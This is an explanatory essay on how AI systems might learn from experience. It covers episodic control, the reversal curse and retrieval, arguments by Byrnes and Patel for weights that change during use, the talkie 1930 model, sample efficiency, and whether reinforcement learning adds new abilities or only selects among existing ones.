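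A harder test used three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1% of situations matched one already in the agent's table. In these mazes, the agent averaged the values of the 50 most similar situations in the table. In a maze with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, it took fewer than 3 million frames, or about 14 hours of play, to reach a level that a leading policy-gradient method took over 40 million steps to match. In another maze, with one apple and three lemons at its four ends, the policy-gradient method never averaged a score above zero. The episodic agent did, but only after 20 to 30 million frames, or about a hundred hours of play, so it was still slow by human standards even though it learned from single events.

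An agent that averages 50 neighbours is no longer recalling one event. Lengyel and Dayan had anticipated this, noting that recalling every similar episode and weighting each by its closeness creates general knowledge on the spot. *Neural Episodic Control* (2017), by Alexander Pritzel and others at DeepMind, went further in this direction. A neural network turns each situation into a list of numbers *h*, and the estimated value is a weighted average of stored values v<sub>i</sub>:

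Q = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>, where w<sub>i</sub> = k(h, h<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> k(h, h<sub>j</sub>)

The function *k* measures similarity, for instance as 1 divided by the sum of the squared distance and a small constant. If one stored situation has value 1 and lies at distance 1, and another has value 0 and lies at distance 2, their weights are about 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate is about 0.8. Training adjusts the network so that it places situations with similar values close together.

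The system also corrects stored values, by a rule that *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018) gives as

Q<sub>i</sub> ← Q<sub>i</sub> + α(Q<sup>(N)</sup> − Q<sub>i</sub>)

Q<sup>(N)</sup> is a new estimate from the next *N* steps. With this rule, the entry for the unreliable lever would fall back towards 0.1 over many pulls, so luck would not mislead the agent permanently. However, the entry would then be a running average rather than a record of an event.

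Episodic control also has trouble finding anything better than its first success. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of research on animal memory, describes a comparison of ordinary reinforcement learning, learning from replayed experience, and episodic control. Episodic control learned fastest, but it explored less and got stuck on mediocre solutions. Replay did better in the long run.

Researchers have revived the idea with language models. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses one to add meaning and prior knowledge to the description of each situation, because people's memories of events also contain these. Similar episodes can then be found by what happened rather than by how the screen looked.

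### Learning the weather without remembering the lessons

Experiments on patients suggest that the human brain keeps slow learning and memory for events partly separate. In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) had patients learn to predict which of two outcomes would follow a combination of cues.

Their task is now called the weather prediction task, and *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes its usual form. On each trial, the player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards and predicts rain or sunshine. One card goes with rain 75% of the time and another with sunshine 75% of the time. The other two favour one outcome by only 57% to 43%. After each guess, the player finds out whether it was right. Remembering a single trial helps little, because the same cards may be followed by rain on one trial and sunshine on the next.

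Patients with amnesia learned the task normally but remembered very little of the training session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages a region called the neostriatum, remembered the session but failed to learn the task. Either result alone might only mean that one test was harder than the other, but together they are good evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

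The amnesic patients resemble a reward-trained policy in one respect. Feedback improved their predictions, but they remembered little of the events that caused the improvement.

Kalra (2025), in the later paper *Asking the right questions*, argues that the weather task does not isolate a single kind of learning. Healthy people try to work out the rules consciously at first, and many end up knowing some of them. A patient's performance shows what the undamaged system can do alone, which may differ from what it does in a healthy brain. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that both healthy older adults and Parkinson's patients did badly at the weather task, but only the patients did badly at another task designed to prevent conscious reasoning. Price concluded that the weather task depends on conscious processes.

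Even the basic finding about amnesia is somewhat disputed. Kalra writes that amnesic patients lag behind during the first 50 trials and catch up later. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* says the 1996 study found no deficit for at least the first 50 trials, which fits better with the original report of normal learning.

The hippocampus may also do more than store events. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* used a weather game with no element of chance, in which the outcome depended on a combination of cues, such as a square together with a star. Patients with hippocampal damage were impaired at the game even though they got feedback throughout. So learning from feedback can require the hippocampus when no single cue gives the answer.

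A more radical proposal replaces the two systems with one. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* considers whether amnesia is a change in that system's learning rate. A very low rate would leave hardly any trace of a single event, though practice would still add up, while a very high rate would cause each new event to largely overwrite the ones before it. Amnesic patients learned quickly in the experiment, which points to the high rate. A single learning rate seems less able to explain the Parkinson's patients, who remembered the session without learning the task.

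An experiment on healthy people, which Kalra also reviews, favours at least some separation. Karin Foerde and colleagues gave people a distracting second task while they learned to predict the weather from cards. The distraction reduced what they could say about the cards but did not affect their predictions or the accompanying activity in the striatum.

None of these tasks rewards remembering a particular trial, although remembering individual events helps with many real choices. In a 2017 review, *Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals*, Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw argued that standard theories of reward learning work best for simple choices that people face hundreds of times. Real situations have many features and seldom repeat exactly, so a person may have only a few relevant experiences. Gershman and Daw suggested that people then estimate an option's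 value from memories of individual events, much as Blundell's agent does.

Daw and others had found that people also use running averages, so the brain needs some way to choose between an average and a memory of a single event. Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022), in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, tested whether it chooses sensibly. People could decide using an average learned over many trials or their memory of a single earlier one. They relied more on the single memory when rewards changed often, which made the average less certain. This agrees with Lengyel and Dayan's theory, in which a single memory is most useful while the slower system's estimates are still uncertain.

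### Who taught Aristotle?

The Atari agents used their memories to repeat past successes. More impressively, the rats pursued one goal and later used what they had seen along the way to reach another. Lampinen and colleagues think that training the weights falls short at this kind of reuse, and that episodic recall could help most here.

Lampinen and colleagues consider a model that reads an input *x* and a task cue *t*, such as a document and a question about it, and learns to produce the right answer f(x, t). The model has also learned from other examples how to answer questions like *t′*, a different question about the same document, and could answer *t′* if the document were in its input. They claim that training on *x* with *t* will generally not enable the model to answer *t′* later without *x*, even if the model could have predicted that someone would ask *t′*.

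Their example is a model that has trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question of whom Plato taught.

| Text in the context | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | Right |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

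Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the failure in the last row the reversal curse. It follows quite naturally from how prediction training works. The update makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught". It puts no direct pressure on what the model writes after a question about Aristotle's teacher, because that question is a different input. (A real language model would know the answer anyway, since people have written about Plato and Aristotle in both directions many times. The problem arises with facts that the training data states in only one direction.)

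The right answer in the third row shows that the model can reverse a statement it has just read. Episodic recall would find the old sentence and put it back into the context, which would make the fourth row the same as the third.

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial data, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. One data set contained facts about 1,000 invented things, such as "dax are fiercer than fep," whose reversal is "fep are meeker than dax." The model trained on 20,000 such facts and on the reversals of all but 200, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn that "fiercer" and "meeker" are opposites. Some training examples also stated a fact and its reversal together. The researchers then tested the model on the 200 missing reversals.

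Another data set contained 4,096 secret codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. For every code, the model saw a full definition, 64 messages in that code, and 64 more with the definition attached. In some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definitions but never in a coded message. The model then had to encode a message made only of those symbols, without the definition to look at.

The ordinary models scored close to zero on both tests. They could recite the definition of a code, and could encode the same symbols when the definition was in the context, but they couldn't combine the two abilities, even though all the information they needed was in their weights.

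The maze experiments are closer to the original work with rats. Each maze had 20 objects, and the agent could see only the five-by-five square of spaces around itself. In training, it had to go to 15 of the objects, and it passed the other five many times on the way. The test was to go to one of those five. One version used reinforcement learning from images in 3,072 mazes, and the other trained the agent to imitate ideal routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. Both kinds of agent did far worse with those five objects than with the other 15, though they found some of the five by wandering around.

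Lampinen and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning agents to reconstruct everything they saw as well as to earn reward, so the neglected objects did affect the agents' weights. The failure therefore can't be due only to reward training's tendency to ignore observations. The result is evidence against the idea that knowledge in the weights will automatically be available for new goals. But the agents did not use a learned world model to plan routes, and one that did might well have found the objects, so Sutton's kind of planning agent remains untested.

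### The right episode, supplied by an oracle

Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models a memory. Before each task, the model received three to seven earlier episodes, at least one of which contained the information it needed. In most of the experiments, the others were distractors chosen at random. The models received these episodes in both training and testing.

With this memory, the models did very well on the missing reversals and the secret codes. In the mazes, they reached the neglected objects significantly more often than before, but still much less often than the familiar ones. A maze is probably harder because the agent has to turn an old route into a long series of new actions, whereas reversing a fact takes one step.

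The memory helped less on a fourth data set, which described categories and their properties in more natural text. A model trained on text about other birds having wings can predict that eagles have them too, even if that fact was not in its training text. Where such associations were strong, even the model without a memory answered reversed questions fairly well. When Lampinen and colleagues weakened the associations, both models did worse and the one with a memory had a clearer advantage.

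They also checked other explanations for the benefit. Giving the ordinary model much more text per training step did not help, so the extra text that came with the memories was not the cause. Filling the memory with irrelevant episodes did not help either.

Retrieval worked well only if the model had first learned to use information within a single context. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that stated a fact and its reversal together, the model with a memory got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. Without examples that put a code's definition next to a message, it scored about 6% on the codes. The maze agents showed the same pattern. In normal training, each episode gave the agent five goals in a row in the same maze, so remembering what it had passed on the way to the first goal helped it reach later ones. Agents that trained with one goal per episode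 failed to reach the neglected objects even when they had the right memory.

Episodic recall is connected to the bet that Amodei and others are making. A recalled event helps a model only if the model adapts well in context, and recall could let the model use in one session what it learned in an earlier one.

All these results depended on an oracle, in that the researchers knew the answer and chose which episode to bring back. Any real system has to find the useful episode before it knows the answer. In the imitation version of the mazes, the researchers left out the distractors and supplied only routes that included the target object and started at or near the agent's current position. They found the restriction on starting position necessary.

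Finding the right record may be the hardest part of the problem. Suppose that in March the registry refuses the publishing agent's upload without explanation. The useful record is the notice about large files from a successful upload months earlier. A search for similar situations will more likely find the day the agent's access token expired, which is the wrong lesson. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left this problem aside, and that people also often fail to recall what they need. Their experiments show how much a model could gain from perfect recall, which is an upper limit on what a practical search can deliver.

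### An old technique under another name

One might object that engineers already give models a way to recall particular events. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, software searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. Many companies' assistants use some form of it, and many agents can also search their own notes.

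Lampinen and colleagues concede that, at some level, they are restating that retrieval is useful, but they argue that earlier researchers seldom asked what retrieval can do that training can't. In those earlier studies, the retrieved document often contained the answer word for word, and a model trained on it would have done equally well. In Lampinen and colleagues' own tests, training on the document was not enough, so the benefit must come from having the original text available for a new purpose.

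The reply explains well why an agent's old episodes are worth keeping even after training on them. The weights may hold the facts in a form that lets the agent answer only some questions about them. For engineers, though, the practical advice is mostly to keep improving a technique they already have. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, current systems lack a reliable way to find the relevant event among thousands, and the experiments don't provide one.

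It is also uncertain how far the failure extends to large language models, which train on far more varied text than the small transformers in these tests. Berglund and colleagues had earlier trained models on two separate statements, that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the models could answer in German. This looks very much like latent learning, but Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations from "Latent" to "Pangolin" to "German" might be enough to produce it. They also note that success rates in such studies are usually low, and call for more research on the limits of the failure.

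Developers can also address the problem during training by having a model write out the implications of each document and then training on those as well. A model that has trained on "Aristotle's teacher was Plato" doesn't need to search for the original sentence. But someone has to decide in advance which implications will matter. The 20 objects in one maze give 380 routes from one object to another, and people could ask far more questions than that about a company's records. With recall, that decision can wait until someone asks a question. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other, partly because a search will sometimes miss the relevant episode.

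## The case that weights must change during use

Long contexts and recalled episodes both work by giving a network with fixed weights something to read. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how the brain learns, argued that such a network may keep track of an enormous amount of what it reads but can't become an expert in a new subject, as a person does over years, unless its weights change. Patel reached a similar conclusion a few months later on more practical grounds, by considering the data and memory that learning on the job would require.

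### Information and knowledge

Byrnes starts by distinguishing information, such as the fact that Tuesday's access token had expired, from knowledge. He uses "knowledge" to include new concepts and new ways of approaching problems, and says it builds on itself. His central examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has one procedure for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing itself so that later choices improve. Given enough time, such a learner can go from almost nothing to expert skill, and it finds strategies that nobody showed it.

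Byrnes thinks people who want to solve continual learning with longer contexts or better notes are only solving the problem of lost information. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert, and no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses". A group of human geniuses sealed off for a century would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but he thinks language models with fixed weights would not, however long their contexts. Over a single minute, future models might well match the people, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

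The distinction is hard to apply to real cases. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for a maze with guards, it worked out rules nobody had told it, but it already knew about route-finding. Byrnes would probably call this recombination. He argued the same about programming tasks that take a person eight hours, saying that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. That may be right, but it makes his claim hard to test, because one can explain almost any success as a new combination of familiar ideas.

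### A copy that stops improving

Byrnes argues that a network cannot acquire the ability to learn by copying a learner. Suppose a deep Q-network practises Breakout for a million steps, and a transformer trains on the record until it can predict the moves. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays the game itself. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the deep Q-network did by that point. If the deep Q-network continued for another 10 million moves, it would keep improving and might find strategies unlike anything in the record. Byrnes argues that the transformer would not, even with all 10 million moves in its context.

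Byrnes's reason is that the copy is limited in what it can represent. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would consider every possible program and find the one that produced the moves, including its rule for updating weights. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the calculations that a transformer of that size can do as it reads. The deep Q-network stores what it has learned in several hundred thousand weights, which its update rule changes repeatedly, each change depending on the ones before. The frozen copy would have to work out the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which is no longer imitation.

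He accepts that a network can imitate a small number of weight updates in context, citing 2022 work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. The two-armed bandit also fits his account. A frozen network can master it because the player has to carry only a single count from one pull to the next.

Byrnes considers Algorithm Distillation misleading, although it looks like a counterexample because its transformer copied the histories of learners and then improved on new tasks. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, and then beats the same opponent in two, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. He proposed ending the training record while the teacher is still mediocre and checking whether the student goes on to surpass everything in it. A participant in the online discussion offered a later study as a better counterexample, but conceded after a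 second look that its graph did not show this. Another participant had trained a small network to copy a bandit-playing algorithm for 50 pulls, and the network went on learning until the hundredth. This passes Byrnes's test, but on a very small scale, because a bandit algorithm needs only a few running totals.

### Textbooks on an unknown subject

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that a model can't replace years of learning by reading the results. Developers train a model on text without linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, or anything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, let alone develop the subject further.

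The difficulty, he says, is that each concept builds on earlier ones. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, so a reader must first know what a matrix is and what multiplying by one does. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which can use only the results of the layers below. If the network had 80 layers and needed ten to work out each concept from the previous one, it could get through only eight concepts. A network trained on linear algebra would not have this problem, because its weights would let the lowest layers recognize a matrix.

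Byrnes also offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests to him that models can't easily learn the same concepts during use. Models struggle with unusual private software whose parts depend on one another in ways the internet doesn't describe. He added that mathematicians had not seen the models of early 2026 invent useful new concepts. By July, OpenAI had a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, although a solution doesn't always require a new concept.

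He does not say that language models are stupid or that they could never reach superintelligence, and he leaves open how much of their ability comes from imitation rather than reward training. He also does not rule out continual learning for language models by other means. If a program kept collecting a model's experience and training the weights on it, that would be real continual learning by his definition, whether or not it worked. In the discussion he went further. He doubted both that reward training could teach a fixed network to learn in this way and that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. The argument about fixed weights does not support the second doubt, which is a separate prediction.

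### Explanations a model writes for itself

The most substantial reply was that the limit on layers applies to a single pass through the network. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each token becomes input to later passes. A model with 80 layers can therefore take up to 800,000 sequential steps while writing a 10,000-token answer. If it had just grasped what a matrix is, it could write an explanation, and the lower layers could use that explanation in later passes to work on the next idea. A transformer also keeps the results of processing each earlier token, so the results stored for the full stop at the end of a good explanation might contain a rich summary of it. The commenter argued that these stored results could do much the same job as updated weights.

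Reward training could select for this skill. If a model's explanations helped it solve later parts of a long task, training would make such explanations more likely. The model might learn to write analogies that suit its own lower layers, explain the same thing in several ways, and notice when it had not understood an explanation. The commenter conceded that current models were bad at this and that training them to do it would be inefficient.

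Byrnes answered that a model's notes are just more text. On each pass, the network processes the textbooks and notes afresh, using weights never trained on the subject, and it must understand enough in that pass to write a useful token. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors to such a network in one pass, he sees no reason why its own notes could. A student's notes help her because she was learning while she wrote them. If she sent them back in time to herself before the course, they would be little better than another textbook.

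"Fresh eyes" slightly overstates the point, because the network keeps its stored results and does not process the old text again. But Byrnes is right that a result computed in a high layer can reach the lower layers of a later pass only as a written token, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. This is plenty for some tasks, such as multiplying 347 by 26, where a model can write down 6,940 and 2,082 and then add them without working out either product again. It is less obvious that a model can write down a concept as a finished result, although people do something similar with definitions and notation.

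The disagreement is therefore about whether any text could give a network that hasn't learned linear algebra a working grasp of eigenvectors in one pass. The commenter agreed that Byrnes would be right about linear algebra if there were no such text, but still found it plausible that one would exist for some model in the near future, though slightly less so than before the exchange. Neither had a proof. The commenter also questioned how much this matters, since machine learning and statistics already have well-developed concepts, and a model might automate AI research without learning anything as new as linear algebra once was.

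### A model from 1930 and Python

The nearest thing to Byrnes's experiment is talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights and very little knowledge of the world after 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a modern twin on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing. Because there were no digital computers in 1930, they could use talkie to test whether a model can learn to program purely from text in its context.

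Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, to compare pairs of vintage and modern models trained with increasing amounts of computing. Each model saw some randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then had 100 attempts at every problem and needed only one to succeed. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. The scores are plotted on a scale that ends at 25%, so even the modern models were weak programmers. The test was also generous, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

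Every correct program from a vintage model was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but any arithmetic book from before 1931 would have taught the model that subtraction undoes addition. Programming has its own chain of concepts, such as variables, loops and functions that call themselves, and these short programs don't show whether the model could build one on another.

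The result fits Byrnes's prediction but doesn't test it properly. The model's context holds 2,048 tokens, according to its page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*. That is a few pages of text, too little for a textbook. The training text was also poor, because it came from scans of old print. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. But talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, so bad data probably doesn't explain the whole gap in programming. Some later text also leaked into talkie's training data, since the model has information about the United Nations, and any such leak would help it.

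Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, observes that an intelligent person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, and concludes that talkie can't really do so, though the tests are limited. But the person would learn from experience, through weeks of practice at a computer that reported every mistake, whereas talkie had only a few example functions and could not run any code.

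Further training brought talkie close to its twin on a different test. Talkie was trained on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software, and the resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, solved an average of 4.48% of 446 real problems from open-source software projects. The modern twin, after the same kind of training, became *talkie-web-coder* and solved 5.75%. That is about 20 problems against 26, and talkie's total ranged from 16 to 23 over five runs.

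This would be expected if new skills had to go into the weights. However, 100,000 records contain far more material than the few functions the vintage models read in context, so the amount of material may explain the improvement just as well. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on a textbook and let a second copy read the same book in its context.

### Experience that comes once

Patel's case is more about where the lessons come from than about what a fixed network can understand. He starts from the point that reward training needs "grindable" tasks, which many copies of an agent can repeat. GRPO, for instance, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so it learns nothing from a single attempt, whose reward is the average. A value function can supply a baseline for a single attempt, but luck can still affect that attempt's reward.

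Suppose that hiring a lawyer early raises a new company's chance of survival from 50% to 60%. A researcher looking only at survival would need about 385 companies that hired a lawyer early and 385 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. An AI company can run hundreds of copies of an agent on a programming task in a morning, but a founder has only one company to learn from. She can learn from it because she can often see why things went wrong.

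In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks what kind of practice could teach a model Lyndon Johnson's political skill or Elon Musk's ability to build a rocket company. He considers it an open empirical question whether skills learned on repeatable tasks will carry over to such cases.

Patel also estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that almost none of this improves the models. He compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but may never take an internship. An update shared by all users, like Cursor's, can't be tailored to how one particular office works.

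### The memory that context takes

A model could instead keep the office's ways in its context, but Patel argues that this takes too much memory. For each token a transformer processes, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. Together these lists are called the KV cache. Patel says the cache of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, grows by 320 kilobytes with each token.

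The figure is correct. The model has 80 layers, and each stores a key and a value for 8 groups of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 2.6 million bits

For training, Patel divides the size of the weights by the number of tokens the model trained on:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The model uses about 35 million times as much storage for each token in its context as for each token in its training data.

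| Tokens in context | Size of the cache |
|---|---|
| 128,000 | 42 gigabytes |
| 1 million | 328 gigabytes |
| 600 million, the earlier estimate for six months of work | 197,000 gigabytes |

All users share the same 140 gigabytes of weights, but each user needs a separate cache. Keeping six months of experience in context is impractical for a model built like this one.

But the ratio of 35 million does not measure how much more a model learns from a token in context. A token can add at most about 17 bits of new information. The network computes the other 2.6 million bits from the text and its own weights, and could compute them again if the cache were deleted. A million tokens of plain text take up only a few megabytes, and the cache is so much larger because it keeps the text ready for immediate use. The figure for storage per training token is equally artificial. If Meta had trained the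 same model on 30 trillion tokens, that figure would have halved, although the model would probably have known more. Engineers can also shrink the cache by compressing it or storing less of it, and Patel himself doubts that the network's design is the main obstacle.

Patel has a better argument, based on how people learn a job. An experienced employee remembers a fairly small number of lessons, not a transcript of every working day. Patel thinks that condensing experience into lessons is part of what makes it useful in new situations. As evidence, he mentions rare people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. These cases are too unusual to prove much about memory in general, and they prove even less about machines.

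Patel also doubts that written notes could do the compressing. He imagines a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another student who has never played one. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way. But playing the saxophone is a physical skill, and much office work is easier to put into words.

### How much data a skill takes

Models can learn from a handful of examples in context, but moving lessons into the weights is difficult because training changes them slowly and one user's sessions provide little data. Patel therefore thinks learning on the job depends on sample efficiency, and he compares models with people in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026).

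A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million times as much. By his figures, the ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, so a million is at the high end.

He also says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving cars have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that disputes this kind of comparison, gives about 200 million autonomous miles for Waymo and 10 billion supervised miles for Tesla. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is roughly 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. These totals don't show how much of the driving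 the companies trained on, and Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles.

The standard objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution pre-trained them over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the result. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, with 1% to 2% coding for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes for the whole genome, which is closer, since three billion letters at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. The smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings of the learning process and its goals, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within each lifetime.

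This is a convincing argument against the idea that babies inherit a finished model. It doesn't show that evolution contributed little, because a short program can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The essay on the sample efficiency gap describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a transformer on patterns generated by simple random rules on a grid before training it on language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. That is far less than a factor of 50,000, but it shows that useful preparation need not take up much space. If evolution did find a much better way to learn, current models still lack it.

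Patel also replies that evolution can't explain why additional skills still take so much effort to train. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each office skill, and GRPO may then run hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task. The opposing essay points out that a trained model often picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example. Both can be true, because the experts' examples are used to change the model's weights, while the single example works in context.

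The same essay argues that people bring far more prior knowledge to a new task than the usual comparisons count. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game, then disguised its ladders, keys and monsters. The time players needed rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. The essay also suggests that the brain learns from less data partly because it is so big, with about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the number of weights in one of the largest models.

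Patel's answer on size can be worked out from the Chinchilla scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. It estimates a model's prediction error from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

If a developer has divided the computing budget between *N* and *D* in the best way, the term for size equals β/α times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no error from size, so it could reach the same total with less data. The saving is a factor of

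(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives. So making current models bigger can't close a gap of thousands, if the law still holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to. The law doesn't cover systems that learn in a different way, as Patel thinks the brain does.

Byrnes, too, accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's records, because the teenager has already lived for years. But he points out that no known algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a vastly larger version of an existing game-learning system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. That is a guess, and two years is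 still several hundred times as long as the lessons.

Patel grants that low sample efficiency hardly matters for common work such as accounting, where many users share the cost of training. That cost is much harder to justify for something only one customer needs, such as a firm's own procedure for approving invoices, and the firm may produce only a few dozen examples a year. A model can probably learn the procedure from those examples while they are in its context. To get such lessons into the weights, Patel proposes, among other methods, self-distillation and practice in simulations that the model builds for itself.

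## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among them

Byrnes and Patel want a model's weights to change while it is in use. But changing them through reinforcement learning may add little if it only makes the model do more often what it could already do. Reinforcement learning would then capture less of learning from experience than Silver and Sutton say, since they expect agents to discover strategies that nobody has shown them.

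### What a model can do in many attempts

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Pass@*k* is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* for a large *k* is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

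Reward training can raise one of these figures and lower the other. Suppose the publishing agent faces two problems, an expired access token and an upload that the registry refuses without explanation. Before reward training, it solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% and the second in 0.1%.

| Attempts at each problem | Average before training | Average after training |
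|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained agent is much better for a user who wants one answer, but it has almost lost its solution to the unexplained refusal.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared reward-trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before reward training. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, among others, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821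 olympiad-level problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers raised its score however many attempts it was given.

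The size of the experiment in the table partly explains its result. With 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, 450 steps gave each of the 2,000 training problems about 230 attempts. If the base model solved a problem less than once in several hundred attempts, training would probably never have rewarded a solution to it. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

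The pattern persists in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

To find out what the gain on a single attempt consists of, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing an answer within it. On the problems where training had helped in this way at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they could write 64,000 tokens. When the limit was generous, the trained models gained mostly by being right more often on problems both could solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage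 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. However, the starting models had all already learned long reasoning, many of them from stronger models, so reinforcement learning had less left to add.

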